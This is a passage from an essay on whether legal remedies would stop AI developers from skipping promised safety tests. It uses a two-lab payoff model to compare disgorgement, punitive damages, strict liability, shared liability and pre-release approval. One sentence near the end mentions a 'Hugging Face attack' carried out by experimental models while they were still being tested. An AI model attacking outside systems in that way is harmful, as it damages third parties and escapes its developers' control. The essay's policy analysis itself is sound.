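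A judge can act sooner by ordering a developer to hold back a release while the case continues. To get such an order, the claimant would have to know about the breach before the release and persuade the judge that the case was strong. Musk sought a similar order against OpenAI's restructuring, but the judge denied it.

### Two labs and one test

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a post published by Oxford's law faculty, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer cuts corners because it can't trust the others not to, although all of them might prefer that everyone be careful.

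Suppose the invented lab has one rival, and both have promised an eight-week test. If both run it, neither gains or loses anything. If only one skips it, that lab gains $300m and the other loses $200m as customers leave. If both skip it, neither gets a lead, and each has an expected loss of $100m from the higher risk of an accident that would bring restrictions on the whole industry.

Without a remedy, the lab does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. It gains $300m instead of nothing if the rival tests, and loses $100m instead of $200m if the rival skips. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip and end up $100m worse off than if they had kept their promises.

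Now suppose a court takes whatever the lab gained compared with running the test. That is $300m if the rival tested and $100m if it didn't. Losing the case costs the lab another $200m in legal fees and lost business. With an enforcement probability of p, skipping is worth

300 − p × (300 + 200) if the rival tests, and

−100 − p × (100 + 200) if the rival skips, in millions of dollars.

| The lab's choice | Result if the rival tests | Result if the rival skips | What the two labs end up doing |
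|---|---|---|---|
| Test | $0 | −$200m | |
| Skip, no remedy | $300m | −$100m | Both skip |
| Skip, 20% enforcement | $200m | −$160m | Both skip |
| Skip, 50% enforcement | $50m | −$250m | One tests and one skips |
| Skip, 70% enforcement | −$50m | −$310m | Both test |

If the probability of disgorgement, p, is above 60%, each lab does better by testing, whatever its rival does. If p is between 33% and 60%, a lab gains from skipping the tests only if its rival runs them, so one lab skips and the other tests. If p is below 33%, both skip. Without the $200m of other losses, each lab would be indifferent between testing and skipping even if disgorgement were certain.

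The court might also measure the gain against the wrong baseline. If both labs skipped testing, each could show that it was $100m worse off than if both had tested, and argue that it had no profit to give up. If the court accepted this, the 33% threshold would rise to 50%. The correct baseline is what the lab would have earned if it had tested and its rival had still skipped.

Labs would also respond differently if the court paid the award to a rival that kept its promise. At 20% enforcement, a lab that ran the test while its rival skipped it would then lose $140m on average instead of $200m. It would lose $160m by skipping too, so one of the two labs would run the test. The lab that tested would also have a good reason to look for breaches by its rival and sue over them. *Korea Supply* rules out paying the award to a rival under California's Unfair Competition Law.

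### A prize the court cannot take

The $300m leaves out any lasting advantage from being first. Suppose the lab releases early while its rival is still testing, and also gains $3bn from cheaper investment, better staff and a stronger next model, none of which anyone can prove in court. Even if enforcement is certain, the lab pays $500m in total and comes out $2.8bn ahead.

A much smaller prize would also make skipping the tests worthwhile. If the rival tests and the chance of enforcement is 70%, any unrecoverable prize above $50m is enough. If enforcement is certain, the threshold rises to $200m, which equals the lab's other losses from the case. At Anthropic's highest market value in November 2026, a 1% rise was worth about $20bn, or 100 times that threshold.

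Disgorgement works best when releasing early mainly means a few more weeks of sales, and worst when a developer thinks a short lead could decide who dominates the industry. An order to hold back the developer's next model would directly reduce the value of that lead, but only if it came before the lead had given the developer a lasting advantage.

Florida's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model to beat Google and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Nobody has proved these claims in court. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and Florida sued in June 2026, so OpenAI had two years to benefit from any lead the timing gave it.

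### A rival beyond the court's reach

Some rivals would face no remedy. A foreign developer might have no assets that an American court could seize, and another developer might never have promised to test. In the two-lab game, such a rival would always skip testing, so only the column where the rival skips matters.

Disgorgement can still deter the lab in that position if the chance of enforcement is above 33%, but the lab then loses $200m to a less careful competitor. The public gets one tested model instead of none, though more customers may use the untested one. If falling behind cost the lab $700m instead of $200m, the threshold would rise to 75%.

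A lab in this position could more easily withdraw its promise before breaking it. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its unilateral pledge in February 2026, although no court was threatening to take its profits. A real prospect of disgorgement would give every developer another reason to promise less.

Developers could instead make conditional promises, such as to run the test as long as their main rivals do. If a rival skipped it, the lab could lawfully skip it too. Labs would no longer fear being the only one to keep a promise, but one careless developer could release all the others from their commitments.

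### The company and the people in it

Executives, employees and investors decide what a company does, and they don't bear its losses equally. Suppose an executive owns 2% of the hypothetical lab and will get a $10m bonus if the model comes out on time. Her share of the $300m gain is $6m. Even if a court is certain to take the gain from the company later, she loses only that $6m and keeps the bonus, which leaves her $10m better off before legal costs.

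An ordinary employee has even less at stake in the award. Someone who owns 0.01% of the company would bear $30,000 of it, which is a very weak reason to report a skipped test if reporting it puts $2m of shares at risk.

Investors can sell their shares before judgment. If the breach is still secret, an investor with 5% of the lab can sell at a price that includes its $15m share of the gain, and the buyers will bear the cost of any award. If the breach is public, buyers should pay less because they know an award is possible. With a 20% chance of enforcement, they would expect the award to cost the company $60m, so the investor's stake would lose about $3m in value. A public listing like Anthropic's makes selling easier.

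Some claimants are therefore suing individuals as well. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. Its suit also seeks disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court could take the executive's $10m bonus as well as the company's profit, her gain would fall to zero. A clawback in her contract might achieve this more easily, as long as it covered breaches of safety commitments and not just misstated accounts.

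A founder who believes that a careless competitor would otherwise build the most powerful AI may skip a test even at a financial loss. The threat of losing $300m might not deter that founder, but a court order delaying the release would still work.

### When nobody is left to collect

A lab may also expect never to face the judgment. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate for. In the most extreme case, no court, claimant or company would be left. The developer's own people would suffer too, so they have some reason to be careful, but they have no financial reason to consider what everyone else would lose.

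Suppose skipping the test creates a 5% chance of an accident that does $1bn of damage, a 0.5% chance of a $100bn disaster, and a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. Any price for the last is artificial, but at $100tn the expected harm is

$50m + $500m + $1bn = $1.55bn.

If the lab has $4bn and must pay for all the harm it causes, it expects to pay $50m for the accident, $20m for the disaster and nothing for the catastrophe. The $70m in expected damages is less than the $300m gain from skipping the test, so the lab skips it.

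Disgorgement has an advantage here because a claimant doesn't have to wait for harm. The lab breaks its promise when it skips the test, and in more than 94% of cases nothing goes wrong afterwards, so the lab and the courts still exist and the $300m can be recovered. Enforcing a promise to test can therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe that no court could compensate. But the award would be $300m whether the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000 or one in 100.

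### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before the harm occurs. When an AI system causes an accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is to make the damages developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

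In the example, damages for the $1bn accident would have to cover almost all of the $1.55bn in expected harm. The accident has a 5% chance of happening, so the total award would be about $30.6bn. The lab could pay only $4bn, so its expected cost would be $220m, still less than the $300m gain. A February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026) presented Weil's answer, which is to require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the lab and its insurer could together pay $10bn, the expected cost would be $550m, and the insurer would have a strong reason to insist on the test.

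The award would also be about 30 times the damage. American courts generally treat punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation as unconstitutional, so Weil's plan would probably need a large change in the law.

The most serious weakness of Weil's proposal is that some catastrophes may arrive without a smaller accident first. Weil accepts this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He also accepts that courts can't sensibly hold a leading lab liable for the harm it does by making its rivals hurry. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he grants that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the award largely on how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That test is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to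 estimate the reduction from very little evidence.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI.

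Disgorgement would complement Weil's proposal, because it applies when the lab skips a test and no accident follows. But at 20% enforcement and with only $4bn to lose, the lab would expect to pay at most $280m under both, so it would still skip the test.

### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. It applies only when the harm reaches 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which already carry strict liability. It also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access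 to the evidence.

The bill would stop developers from using contracts to push liability onto their customers. A developer that published its weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury.

The strongest objection is that the bill applies to the harms a developer is least able to pay for. In the example, the bill would add only $70m to the expected cost of skipping the test. It would usually not cover an accident that did $900m of damage and injured nobody. Shavell's work also suggests that a developer with limited assets would take more care if it had to pay only when it had been careless.

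Unlike disgorgement, the bill would make compensation easier to get. It leaves other legal claims in place, so a state could adopt both the bill and disgorgement. If they were enforced 20% of the time, the two together would cost the lab about $130m on average.

### Liability shared among rivals

Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier lab caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, the other labs would cover the rest. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set each lab's share. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails.

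If the hypothetical lab caused the $100bn disaster, it would pay $4bn and its rivals would pay $96bn. If skipping the test adds a 0.5% chance of the disaster, it costs the rivals $480m on average. They could pay the lab $300m to run the test and still save $180m. More plausibly, they would set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done, and refuse to cover a member that skipped its tests.

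This is the only one of the four proposals that gives competitors a direct reason to look for each other's breaches. Competitors understand the technology better than most regulators do. But they might struggle to pay $96bn, and each might leave the monitoring to the others. Developers could also use joint safety rules to keep out new competitors.

The more basic problem is that the formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size much better than its care. A large, cautious lab could therefore owe more than a small, reckless one, and a rival abroad might owe nothing.

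Friedman designed the scheme to work on top of other rules, and disgorgement would complement it. A rival that discovered a skipped test could report it to the attorney general, who could take the profit before any disaster.

### Approval before release

Regulators could also forbid the release of a model until it had passed an approved test. In September 2026, OpenAI itself asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In the two-lab game, required approval removes the option to skip the test. If the rule covers both labs, neither has to worry that its rival will skip the test to release first.

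Friedman's criticism of conventional regulation applies to AI because AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, and developers know more about their models than officials do. A regulator might approve a dangerous model because the official test was out of date. If approval took eight weeks longer than a good test required, the delay could cost a careful lab hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule about releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which experimental models carried out while OpenAI was still testing them.

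| Proposal | Expected cost to the invented lab of skipping the test | Role for disgorgement |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement alone, at 20% enforcement | $60m | |
| Weil's punitive damages | $220m, or $550m with enough insurance | Takes the profit when no accident happens |
| The Future of Life Institute's strict liability | $70m | Takes the profit when harm is below the threshold |
| Friedman's shared liability | $70m, plus $480m for its rivals | Gives rivals something to report before a disaster |
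| Approval before release | The whole $300m, if the regulator blocks the release | Takes the profit from an unapproved release |

Disgorgement would probably work best alongside a licensing law that requires approval before a model is sold. Unlike a voluntary safety framework, the law would create a clear legal duty and name an official who could enforce it. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale without approval, so the chance of enforcement could be close to 90%. At that level, disgorgement, ordinary legal costs and the loss of a few customers would together be enough to deter an early release. A lab that used an unapproved model only for its own research would be much harder to catch.
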